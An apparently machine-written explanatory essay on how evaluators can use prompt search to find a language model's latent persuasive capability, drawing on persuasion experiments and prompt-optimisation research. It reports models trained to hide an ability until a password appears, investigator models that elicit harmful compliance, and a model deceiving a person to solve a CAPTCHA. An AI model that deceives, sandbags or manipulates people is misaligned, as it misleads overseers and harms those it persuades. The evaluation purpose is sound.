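# Eliciting Latent Persuasive Capabilities from Language Models through Prompt Search

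## What is a latent persuasive capability?

Prompt search means trying many prompts on a language model, by hand or by algorithm, and keeping those that score best on a chosen measure. A language model is a program that writes text, and a prompt is the text it starts from. When the measure is how far the model's replies move people's opinions, prompt search helps evaluators find out how persuasive the model can be. This matters because a model whose ordinary replies are bland and even-handed may be much better at changing minds under another prompt, and someone who wants to misuse it will try other prompts. Whether evaluators can rely on such a search, and what they can conclude from its results, depends first on what the search is supposed to find.

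A developer first trains the model on a huge amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), to predict each token from the ones before it. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Reynolds and McDonell (2021) used as their case study in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, learned from hundreds of gigabytes of books, articles, blogs and internet comments. They argue that predicting such text well takes more than grammar, because what people write depends on what they know, want and feel. After this stage, the model only continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further, typically on example conversations and on ratings of its replies, until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political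 Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this on a small scale, using 100,000 example conversations to turn open-source models into chat models.

Whoever runs a service built on the model can also place a system prompt before the conversation, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Persuasion experiments rely heavily on system prompts to give the model a position to argue for and often a strategy, such as telling stories or citing evidence, while the participant sees an ordinary chat window. Prompting does not change the model itself, so it can only draw on what the model has already learned in training.

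### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion here means changing what a person believes or does through communication, by any means short of coercion. The boundaries come from a taxonomy in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024). Coercion works through something like a threat of bodily harm, as when a robber demands a wallet at knifepoint. Persuasion is influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist.

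El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, as when a fitness coach explains the proven health benefits of exercise. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example through false urgency or induced guilt. The same coach would be manipulating a client by shaming them about their body. Deception is the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief. In a case OpenAI reported in 2023, a language model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep bots out) by pretending to be a human with poor eyesight.

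A speaker can manipulate people using only true statements. For example, people may judge a medical treatment differently when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the data are identical, and a speaker can exploit that difference. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition depends on an output's likely effect on the reader's decision-making rather than on the model's intent, so it can be applied without settling the disputed question of whether models have intentions.

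They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. The coach may cite the research and shame the client at the same time. The boundary with coercion is also unclear. They class a chatbot's threat to end the conversation as a manipulative strategy, so calling something a threat is not enough to class it as coercion.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do under some reachable prompt or setup, while its propensity is how often it does something under given conditions, whether or not it works. A model that never tries to make users feel guilty in ordinary use may do so fluently when a system prompt tells it to, and another may flatter every user and persuade none of them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured capability and propensity separately.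 It counted manipulative cues in the model's replies, recorded changes in participants' beliefs and behavior, and found that more cues did not consistently go with more change.

Prompt search aims to measure how persuasive a model can be. The best prompt it finds may be one that no ordinary user would write, so it would be a mistake to treat that prompt's score as an estimate of how much the model persuades people in everyday use. It is probably more dangerous for an evaluator to chat with a model under its default settings, see little persuasion, and report that the model has little ability to persuade.

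### Measuring a change of mind

A text alone cannot show that it convinced anyone, so the evidence has to come from people. For this reason, the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) leaves out studies that score only the wording of a message without asking any recipients.

Persuasion experiments usually ask participants to rate their agreement with a position before and after a conversation, and include a control group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, in the control group, ChatGPT-4o on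 a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards, all participants rated the same stance again.

The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between treated and control participants after the conversation, in percentage points (pp). As a made-up example, if the treated group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 49, the effect is 9 pp. The control group is needed because people may shift a little merely from thinking about the question twice, and the change in the treated group's ratings would include that drift. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so comparing their second ratings alone would be fair. But participants disagree widely from the start, and adjusting for each person's first rating removes much of that noise, which makes the estimate more precise.

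The size of an effect depends on what the control group did and when participants gave their second rating. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control participants information cards that favoured one option, so their effects measure the difference a conversation makes compared with reading those cards. An effect of 9 pp over such cards would be a stronger result than 9 pp over small talk. In the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later.

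The choice of outcome may matter most for a search. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies by asking participants to rate their support for real petitions and to sign them. Arguing from information about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 pp, compared with 23.7 pp for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. The prompt a search identifies as most persuasive, and the size of its effect, can therefore depend on whether the evaluator measures opinions or signatures.

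### The elicitation gap

The target of the search is the largest average persuasive effect of any prompt that someone could find with a given amount of effort. The limit on effort is necessary because there are too many possible prompts to try them all, and because some people can search more of them than others. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources.

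What a study measures is the largest effect over the prompts it tried. The difference between that and the target is the elicitation gap:

G(B) = max { E(p) : p in R(B) } − max { E(p) : p in T }

Here p is a prompt, and E(p) is the model's persuasive effect under that prompt for a fixed population, set of issues and outcome. B is the effort allowed, in money, time and skill. R(B) is the set of all prompts reachable with that effort, and T is the set the evaluators tried. "Max" means the largest effect in a set. Because R(B) contains every prompt in T, the gap G(B) cannot be negative, so a finite search gives only a lower bound on the target. The formula uses true effects, but a study has only estimates from a limited number of participants, and the largest of many noisy estimates will tend to be somewhat too high.

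Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried eight prompts. The basic prompt, which only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could, had an average effect of 8.34 pp across their studies. The most effective, at 10.60 pp, was an information prompt, which told the model to persuade by giving many facts and pieces of evidence. Had they stopped at the basic prompt, the gap would have been at least 2.26 pp, or about a fifth of the information prompt's effect. The formula can't be used to calculate how much a ninth prompt would have added.

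The term comes from tests of other abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, traces the idea to several evaluation groups. Apollo Research observed that models which fail when tested without tools or supporting software often succeed under better elicitation. METR, which tests how well models carry out long tasks, found that for some of those tasks the elicitation method mattered more than the model version. The AI Security Institute cites research that found good elicitation can help about as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training. These findings are reasons to take the gap seriously, but they don't measure its size for persuasion, where the score depends on the person being persuaded.

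Elicitation also includes methods other than prompting, such as giving the model tools or generating several replies and sending only the best one. The 2025 experiments varied the model, the prompt, the post-training and the use of personal data, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations had an effect of 15.9 percentage points. If p in the formula stood for a whole setup of this kind, the target would be higher, and a search over prompts alone would fall further short of it.

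An evaluator can also miss a gap by defining R(B) too narrowly. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) build prompts out of small units, each a short string that reliably changes the model's behaviour. They then estimate how far their best prompt falls short of the best one their sampling methods could supply. They state that the estimate holds only relative to those methods. A change of tone or persona, for example, does not break down into units, so it lies outside their search space. That exclusion may matter little for their tasks, which did not involve persuasion, but it would be odd in a study of persuasion. An evaluator who reports a small gap therefore has to say which prompts counted as reachable.

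### Three meanings of "latent"

People call an ability latent when a model does not show it, but there are different reasons why it might not.

The simplest reason a capability stays latent is that ordinary prompts do not call for it. Reynolds and McDonell found an example in translation. They scored GPT-3's French-to-English output on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. When they reran OpenAI's own prompt format without worked examples, the larger of their two models scored 18.7. With a prompt that had just the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, it scored 33.3, which beat even the original format with ten worked examples, at 27.9. The better prompt contained no information about how to translate French, so the ability was already in the model. This is one task on one family of models, but the reasoning carries over to persuasion. If a one-paragraph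 instruction to use evidence makes a model more persuasive, the evidence did not come from the instruction. Prompt search is well suited to finding abilities of this kind, because a prompt can bring them out.

A model may also withhold an ability by refusing. Post-training can lead a model to decline a request for, say, manipulative messages, and researchers have built tests of whether models turn down unethical persuasion tasks. A refusal is evidence about the model's propensity under that wording. The model may still have the full ability, and a different wording may elicit it, but a search may not find that wording. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, uses models deliberately trained to hide an ability until the prompt contains a password. A prompt with the password elicits the ability, but an evaluator with no clue to the password could try prompts for years without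 finding it. In the terms of the formula, such a prompt exists but lies outside R(B) for any realistic B.

Finally, a model may lack an ability until further training creates it, and no prompt can elicit it before then. "Latent" does not fit such an ability well, because the word is better kept for abilities the model already has but does not show in its ordinary responses, as with unprompted and withheld abilities. An evaluator may still care about abilities that only new training would create, since anyone with a copy of an open-source model can train it further.

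It is easier to define the difference between an absent ability and a hidden one than to tell them apart in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues made open-source models 2.32 pp more persuasive on average by using a reward model, a second model trained to predict how far a reply will move someone's opinion. At each turn, the reward model picked the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies. This did not require changing the persuading model, which could already write the better replies but did not write them every time. They also compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they assumed were equal in scale and differed only in OpenAI's post-training. The later version was 3.5 pp more persuasive. Perhaps the new post-training created that extra ability, or perhaps the right prompt would have drawn it from the older version. The experiment tested eight prompts on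 each version, which is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

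## How does a search over prompts work when people are the test?

In 2021 Reynolds and McDonell proposed that writing a prompt is a kind of programming in ordinary language. On their account, a prompt picks out a task that the model has already learned. The writer can name the task, show worked examples, or set a scene that implies it, such as a dialogue between a teacher and a student. A good prompt also rules out unwanted continuations, because many different kinds of writer could have continued a vague one.

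Prompting differs from programming because nobody can tell from a prompt's wording how well a model will perform under it, whereas a programmer can often work out from the code what a program will do. In Reynolds and McDonell's translation tests, a prompt that introduced a masterful French translator scored 26.5 on BLEU with the smaller of their GPT-3 models, against 23.5 for a prompt that gave only the names of the two languages. With the larger model, the translator prompt scored slightly lower than the names alone. Evaluators therefore have to try prompts and measure the results. Reynolds and McDonell also suggested having the model do some of the writing, using a "metaprompt" from which it produces its own prompt for a task. Many automatic methods now work this way.

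### The search loop

Automatic prompt search is usually called *prompt optimisation*. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) measures the budget for such a search in rollouts, each of which is one run of the system under a candidate prompt. In a persuasion study, a rollout is one conversation with one participant.

Most methods go through the same steps:

1. Propose a set of candidate prompts.
2. Run the model under each candidate and average the scores.
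3. Keep the best candidates and drop the rest.
4. Write new candidates, often variations on the survivors, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising.
5. Test the winner on fresh data that played no part in the search.

An early example is Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) tested on 24 simple language tasks. APE shows a language model a few pairs of inputs and correct outputs and asks what instruction could have produced them. It scores the suggested instructions on a small part of the training data, drops the weak ones, and tests the rest on more data. The winning instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks. Averaged over the middle half of the results, they scored 0.810, against 0.749 for the human prompts.

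Zhou and colleagues also tried step 4, asking the model for variations on the best instructions. This improved the pool as a whole, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so they left the step out by default. These were easy tasks, and more rounds might help on harder ones.

### Where the next prompt comes from

The simplest way to get candidate prompts is for researchers to write them by hand, as in the eight-prompt experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues. Such a list is easy to interpret because each prompt stands for a known strategy, but it can't include strategies the researchers didn't think of.

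A model can suggest candidates instead. APE's method needs examples of correct outputs, which persuasion doesn't have. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), the method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), fits persuasion better because it can work from scores. In each round, a language model receives a description of the task, a list of earlier prompts with their scores and usually a few sample problems, and writes a new prompt. The new prompt and its score go on the list for the next round. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reproduces such a list for school maths problems, where the prompt is the phrase that opens the model's answer. An empty opening scored 40 out of 100, "The answer is" scored 51 and "Let's solve the problem" scored 72. The model has to infer from the list what the better phrases have in common.

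A score doesn't show why a prompt failed, so the method in *GEPA* (2025) also uses the record of each run, including the model's reasoning and tool use. A language model reviews these records, notes what went wrong, and revises the prompt to fix it. The "genetic" part of the method combines lessons from prompts that each did best on some of the examples, even if their average score was lower. GEPA beat MIPROv2, then the leading prompt optimiser, by more than 10%, and often made large gains from only a few runs.

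Learning from so few records would be very useful in persuasion research, where the records would be conversation transcripts and participants' ratings. But unlike the correctness of a maths answer, a participant's rating may change for reasons unrelated to the model's last argument. A model reviewing ten transcripts could easily draw a confident lesson from noise.

*Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for evaluators who get only one overall score per prompt and can test only a few prompts. People running persuasion experiments are in a similar position. The method uses Bayesian optimisation, a standard technique for choosing which expensive test to run next. A language model is given the prompts tried so far, with their scores, and names a few features that might matter, such as how strongly a prompt asks for evidence. Then, without access to the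 scores, it rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature. A statistical model uses these ratings to predict the scores of untried combinations of ratings, with a margin of uncertainty for each. The search picks combinations with high predicted scores or high uncertainty, and the language model writes prompts to match them.

Lin and colleagues limited each search to 30 prompts, in six batches of five, on ten reasoning and knowledge tasks. They compared their method with APE and OPRO, both adapted to use only the overall scores. The best prompt their method found did at least as well as APE's in 78% of comparisons and OPRO's in 79%. The gains were often small, as on grade-school maths, where the method reached 83.3% accuracy and APE reached 83.0%. Its largest lead over the next-best method was on logical expressions, where it reached 76.8% and APE reached 71.9%.

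They also proved a bound on how much such a search can miss. If a prompt is within δ of the best according to the features, it is within

δ + 2CLη

of the true best. Here η is the largest error in the feature ratings, compared with an ideal set of features, and C and L limit how sharply the score can change as the features change. The result covers a finite set of prompts and assumes that similar prompts get similar scores. It looks like a ceiling on the elicitation gap, but an evaluator can't calculate it, because nobody has the ideal features to compare with.

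Lin and colleagues took all their scores from fixed sets of questions, with the model always giving its most probable answer, so repeating a test should give much the same score. But a persuasion prompt would get a different score from a second group of participants than from the first. Lin and colleagues did not try the method on live users, and they warn that someone could use it to optimise a harmful goal.

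### Investigator models

Another approach is to train a model to write the prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, built investigator models that take a description of a behaviour and produce a prompt meant to elicit it from a target model. They first collected ordinary prompts and the target's responses, and trained the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. The investigator then wrote several prompts for each desired response, and further training favoured those that made that response more likely. After this training, the investigator tended to rely on one strategy, such as telling the target to repeat a sentence. Li and colleagues therefore ran more rounds with a penalty for prompts similar to those from earlier rounds, which pushed it towards new strategies.

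The investigators succeeded on all 50 harmful requests in a standard test against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They got the model to support common misconceptions in 85% of cases and to show signs of disordered behaviour, taken from a psychiatric manual, in 81%. Each rate is based on the best of 25 attempts per case, so a single prompt would succeed less often. Li and colleagues note that the automatic grader for the harmful requests sometimes counts a failure as a success.

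Prompts developed against the small model worked on 98% of the harmful requests with a larger Llama model. With GPT-4o they worked on 28% as a system prompt and 16% as a user message, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet they worked on 26%. These models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how current models would respond.

An investigator could help a persuasion study get past refusals, since a program can check whether the target wrote the requested message. Training an investigator to find the most persuasive prompt is much harder, because training needs many thousands of quick scores and persuasion scores have to come from people.

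### Why some edits help and others hurt

Optimisers repeatedly make several kinds of edit, and these don't suit every task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, compared successive versions of prompts from three optimisers on eleven benchmarks. Their main analysis used 2,095 pairs, each made up of a prompt and its revision. They recorded the kind of edit and the change in accuracy for each pair, and adjusted for differences between the starting prompts.

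Four associations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Adding general directives such as "make sure to" was associated with a 10.3-point drop in maths accuracy, and adding demands for brevity or simplicity with an 8.3-point drop on logic. On step-by-step tasks, more redundant information was associated with a 6.0-point drop, while asking the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a 6.2-point gain.

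These are correlations, and the biggest one could arise because an optimiser adds directives when a prompt is already doing badly. The maths result also comes mostly from one of two datasets, where the raw difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 in the other. Both step-by-step results rest on a single dataset, although every finding rests on at least two according to the paper's conclusion.

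None of the benchmarks involved persuasion, so an evaluator can learn little from the list of good and bad edits about what would persuade people. It is more useful to know that the edits an optimiser makes most often can make a prompt worse. An optimiser that regularly adds caution and structure to a prompt might make a persuasive model dull, and only a test with people would reveal this.

### How many conversations one comparison takes

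To score a prompt in a persuasion study, the evaluators have to recruit people, pay them, and let each one talk to the model, whereas scoring a prompt on a benchmark means running a few hundred questions through a computer.

Using people as the test also makes it harder to compare prompts. When the test is a set of questions, an optimiser can give the same question to two prompts and see which one gets it right, so a hard question counts against both equally. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) emphasises such comparisons, tracking which items a new prompt fixes and which it breaks. But a participant who has just changed their mind can't have the conversation afresh under another prompt. Noels and colleagues found that most persuasion experiments with language models show each participant only one kind of message, so differences between participants add noise to the comparison between prompts.

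The number of conversations needed follows from a standard formula. Suppose the participants' final ratings, after adjustment for their first ones, have a standard deviation of 20 points on the 0–100 scale. The evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two prompts, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of conversations per prompt is then

n = 2 × 20² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 6,300 / d²

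The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. n is about 1,200 for a difference of 2.3 pp, which is roughly the gap between the basic prompt and the information prompt in the 2025 experiments. For a difference of 1 pp, n is about 6,300. The median conversation in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders lasted 14 minutes. At that length, testing two prompts that differ by 1 pp would take almost 3,000 hours of conversation.

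The two figures are based on an assumed standard deviation of 20 points. At 30 points, they rise to about 2,700 and 14,100. Testing more prompts also requires a larger sample for each one. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, and a strict correction for testing every pair would roughly double the sample needed for each prompt.

These figures rule out most of the automatic methods in their usual form. Even the search by Lin and colleagues, which tries only 30 prompts, would need 30,000 conversations at 1,000 per prompt, and it still could not reliably separate prompts that differ by a point or two. Language models could play the participants to reduce the number of people needed, but that only helps if they react to the prompts much as people do.

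### The winner looks better than it is

A search that picks the prompt with the highest score tends to pick one whose score was raised by luck. Suppose every prompt is equally good and each gets 1,000 conversations. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, each prompt's average has a standard error of 20/√1,000, or about 0.63 points. Some averages will be above the true value and some below, and the search will choose one that is too high.

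With eight prompts, the highest average is about 1.42 standard errors above the true value, so the winning prompt looks about 0.9 percentage points better than it is. With 100 prompts, the gap is about 2.51 standard errors, or 1.6 percentage points. An evaluator who reported these scores would be claiming an improvement that came only from selecting the highest average.

The error grows slowly with the number of prompts if each one still gets 1,000 conversations, but much faster if the evaluators divide a fixed number of conversations among more prompts. Dividing 8,000 conversations among 100 prompts gives each one only 80, and the top-scoring prompt would look about 5.6 pp better than it is. That is more than half the whole effect of the information prompt in the 2025 experiments. The error is usually smaller when the prompts differ in effectiveness, because the top-scoring prompt is then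 often the best one, but the evaluators can't know in advance whether they differ.

Taneja (2025), in *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem*, gives a small example of a prompt scoring much better during a search than on new examples. At each step, the search tried every available edit, such as shortening the prompt or adding examples, and kept the two best prompts. On a reasoning task, the best prompt's accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.80 on the examples used in the search, but only from 0.20 to 0.50 on new ones. Taneja attributes the difference to overfitting, meaning that the search fitted the prompt to the quirks of its few examples. However, the search scored prompts on just five examples, and the starting prompt also did worse on the new ones, so some of the difference may come from the examples themselves.

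The remedy is a confirmation sample. The evaluators fix the winning prompt, randomly assign new participants to the winner or a control conversation, and report only the result from this new sample. Luck in the search can't inflate that result, because the new participants had no part in choosing the prompt. With 1,000 people in each group and the same standard deviation as before, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points. The result estimates how persuasive the chosen prompt is with people like those recruited. To find out whether the prompt beats the runner-up, the evaluators have to include the runner-up in the new sample too.

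### Dropping weak prompts early

Giving every prompt the same number of conversations wastes many of them on prompts that are clearly not the best. An adaptive design uses early results to decide which prompts to test with later participants. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) connects this to a well-studied problem in statistics, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with a limited number of pulls. Each prompt corresponds to a machine, and each run of the prompt corresponds to a pull of its arm.

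Suppose the evaluators have eight prompts and 9,600 conversations. An equal split gives each prompt 1,200, enough to tell apart two prompts that differ by 2.3 percentage points. They could instead start with 400 conversations per prompt and drop the worse half, run 800 more on each of the remaining four and drop the worse half again, then run 1,600 more on each of the last two. Each round uses 3,200 conversations, so the total is the same, but the two finalists get 2,800 each, enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 percentage points.

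The risk is losing a good prompt early. If one prompt is truly 2.3 pp better than seven equal rivals, the first round would eliminate it only about 2% of the time, but this rises to about 18% if it is just 1 pp better. So the design works well for finding a clear winner and less well for choosing among several good prompts. A confirmation sample is still necessary because the finalists advanced partly through luck.

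Testing prompts on people also causes difficulties that benchmarks don't. If a political scandal breaks between two rounds, opinions may shift for reasons unrelated to the prompts, so each round needs its own control group and a fresh random assignment. The evaluators must also wait for results before starting the next round. The wait is short if participants give their rating right after the conversation, but if the outcome is their opinion a month later, three rounds take at least three months.

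Health researchers have already run adaptive designs with human participants. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a trial in which people received daily messages encouraging them to exercise. In one arm, a contextual bandit chose the type of message and a language model wrote it to suit the person. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that learns from earlier responses which type to send to which kind of person. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) describes a field study with similar methods, in which the bandit learned from participants' ratings of how helpful each message was.

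Neither study searched for the most persuasive prompt. The bandit chose among types of message, and a message that people find helpful may not change what they do. Such algorithms are also designed to send good messages throughout the trial, so they soon favour whatever seems to be working. The paper on best-arm identification notes that this is an inefficient way to find the best option. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* acknowledges that these bandits often need large samples too.

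No published study seems to have used an algorithm to search adaptively over prompts, scoring them by how far real people changed their opinions. One may exist in a neighbouring field, and a company could have run such a search on its own users without publishing it. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used comes fairly close, but it chose among replies and did not change the prompts. The best human evidence on prompts comes from experiments that compared a few prompts written in advance.

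## How much does the choice of prompt change a model's effect on people?

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) was one of the first studies to compare persuasion prompts. Models wrote short arguments on policy questions under four prompts. One asked for a compelling case, another cast the model as an expert persuasive writer, a third asked for logical reasoning, and the last let the model make up facts and sources. The last prompt produced the most persuasive arguments. But the main aim was to compare models with one another and with human writers, so the headline results averaged over the four prompts.

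*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports far larger experiments in which people conversed with the models. The experiments covered 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, and each persuasive conversation used one of eight prompts picked at random. The main results for the eight prompts match those in the July preprint, though a few other figures changed slightly. For example, the estimated effect of the most persuasive setups on people who initially disagreed fell from 26.5 to 26.1 percentage points.

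### How the experiments worked

The researchers recruited adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Many took part more than once, so the 76,977 participants came from 42,357 separate accounts. Each person rated three statements about an issue, explained their view in their own words, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the statements again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

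The first of three studies ran from December 2024 to January 2025. Participants talked with one of 13 models about one of ten issues, and then with GPT-4o about an issue from a much longer list. The second study, in March and April 2025, tested ways of training models specifically to persuade. The third, in April and May, compared four commercial models: two versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5, and xAI's Grok-3.

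Seven of the eight prompts described a way to persuade, and most of these came from research on how people persuade each other:

- **Information** told the model to offer many facts and pieces of evidence.
- **Debate** combined rhetorical techniques that researchers had identified in transcripts of debates in the UK Parliament.
- **Norms** emphasised that other people, especially similar or important ones, already agree.
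- **Storytelling** relied on personal experiences and narrative.
- **Moral reframing** tied the position to values the listener already holds.
- **Deep canvassing**, a method from door-to-door campaigning, drew out the listener's own views before making any argument.
- **Combined** described all of these strategies and let the model use any or none of them.

The eighth was the basic prompt, which named no strategy.

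A model may not use the strategy its prompt specifies, so the researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 of the conversations for signs of each strategy. The models had mostly used the one they were told to use.

### The eight prompts compared

The table shows how much more or less persuasive each prompt was than the basic prompt, in percentage points. The first study has two columns because it included two conversations.

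| Prompt | Study 1, first conversation | Study 1, second conversation | Study 2 | Study 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +1.41 | +2.65 | +2.05 | +2.81 | +2.29 |
| Combined | +1.29 | +0.86 | +1.73 | +1.87 | +1.37 |
| Debate | +1.97 | +1.11 | +0.72 | +1.16 | +1.26 |
| Norms | +0.54 | +0.21 | +0.32 | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | −0.64 | +0.75 | +0.32 | −0.80 | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | −0.53 | −0.25 | −0.77 | −1.82 | −0.78 |
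| Deep canvassing | −1.51 | −0.68 | −0.69 | −3.47 | −1.53 |

The information prompt was 27% more persuasive than the basic prompt (10.60 pp against 8.34 pp, both relative to the control group). It also clearly outperformed the other prompts. The 95% interval for its gain over the basic prompt was 1.84 to 2.75 pp, compared with 0.92 to 1.81 pp for the combined prompt, which ranked second.

Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy. An evaluator who had tested only deep canvassing, which has a good record in field experiments with human canvassers, would have measured an effect of about 6.8 pp and missed more than a third of the effect the information prompt produced. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this result is weak evidence about deep canvassing or storytelling in general. For example, people may see an AI as less empathic than a human, which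 would most hurt the strategies that depend on empathy.

The combined prompt tests whether a model can find the best strategy itself. Its instructions included the information strategy, so the model could have followed that strategy alone and matched the information prompt, which had the largest effect. Instead, the combined prompt's effect was 0.9 pp smaller. In the third study, the model made about 12 factual claims per conversation under the combined prompt, compared with about 22 under the information prompt. These models evidently didn't identify the best strategy or didn't act on it, so an evaluator can't replace a search by telling a model about every strategy and letting it choose.

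The first column shows how easily a search can choose the wrong prompt. After the first conversation of the first study, the debate prompt led the information prompt by about half a point. Even with some 22,000 participants by then, or nearly 3,000 per prompt, that lead could still have been due to chance. The information prompt won every later comparison. An evaluator who had stopped then and chosen the debate prompt would have lost about one percentage point of persuasive effect, judging by the overall averages.

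### Some models gained more than others

The gain averages 2.29 pp but varies widely between models. This table, from the third study, compares the information prompt with the average of the other seven. A claim counts as accurate if an automated fact-checker scored it above 50 out of 100.

| Model | Persuasive effect: information / other prompts | Claims per conversation: information / other | Accurate claims: information / other |
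|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.4 / 8.5 pp | 10.9 / 2.9 | 84% / 90% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 15.4 / 11.8 pp | 27.8 / 9.4 | 62% / 78% |
| GPT-4.5 | 15.5 / 10.5 pp | 22.3 / 8.3 | 72% / 82% |
| Grok-3 | 11.8 / 9.0 pp | 35.3 / 13.0 | 45% / 73% |

The information prompt added 5.0 percentage points to GPT-4.5's effect but only 1.9 to the older GPT-4o's, and the statistical evidence for this difference is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the March 2025 GPT-4o as gaining significantly more than the older version, but in their main analysis that difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

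The choice of prompt can affect how an evaluator ranks models. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o were equally persuasive under the information prompt, but the newer GPT-4o was 1.3 pp more persuasive under the other seven prompts. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o was 5.1 pp under the information prompt and 2.0 pp under the others. An evaluator who tests every model with the same mediocre prompt may therefore underestimate the strongest persuaders the most, so using an identical prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

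### Does the number of claims explain it?

The information prompt asks for facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues propose that these facts are what persuade people. They measure *information density*, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 such claims from the models' messages. To test the method, they asked two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 messages. The fact-checkers' counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.87.

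Across the eight prompts, those that led to more claims also tended to change more minds. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasion, and the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77. Similarly, the reward model made open-source models more persuasive and increased the number of claims they made. The expected number of claims in each experimental condition accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that all the conditions together could explain, and for 75% among the commercial models.

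A language model that counts claims might respond to a factual-sounding style, so the researchers repeated the analysis with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned. These ratings correlated even more strongly with persuasion, at 0.90. This eases the concern about counting, but people may say they learned a lot because they have just changed their minds.

There is good evidence that information density affects persuasion, but weaker evidence that it is the main cause. Several of the study's numbers don't fit a simple rule that more claims mean more persuasion.

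The first problem is that the correlation of 0.77 is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anything from very weak to nearly perfect. There are only eight prompts to compare, even though each appears in four sets of conversations.

The norms prompt is a clearer exception. In the third study it produced 12.0 claims per conversation, almost three times as many as the basic prompt, yet it was 0.9 pp less persuasive. The combined prompt produced 12.4 claims and was 1.9 pp more persuasive than the basic prompt, which puts it 2.8 pp ahead of the norms prompt with nearly the same number of claims. Presumably the content of the claims matters. A claim that most people support a policy can be checked, but it may give a doubtful listener little reason to support it.

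Grok-3 is an exception. Under the information prompt, it made 35 claims per conversation, more than any other model in the third study, but its effect was almost 4 percentage points below GPT-4.5's. Perhaps its claims were less relevant or less believable, or perhaps people can't take in 35 claims in nine minutes.

The average of 0.30 pp per claim also predicts some of the other results badly. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open-source models, which at that rate would add about 0.35 pp, but the actual gain was 2.32 pp. Most of that gain must have come from something other than more claims, such as better claims or better answers to the person's objections. In the third study, the information prompt led to 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt. That should have added 5.2 pp but added only 2.8 pp, perhaps because later claims in a conversation add less than early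 ones.

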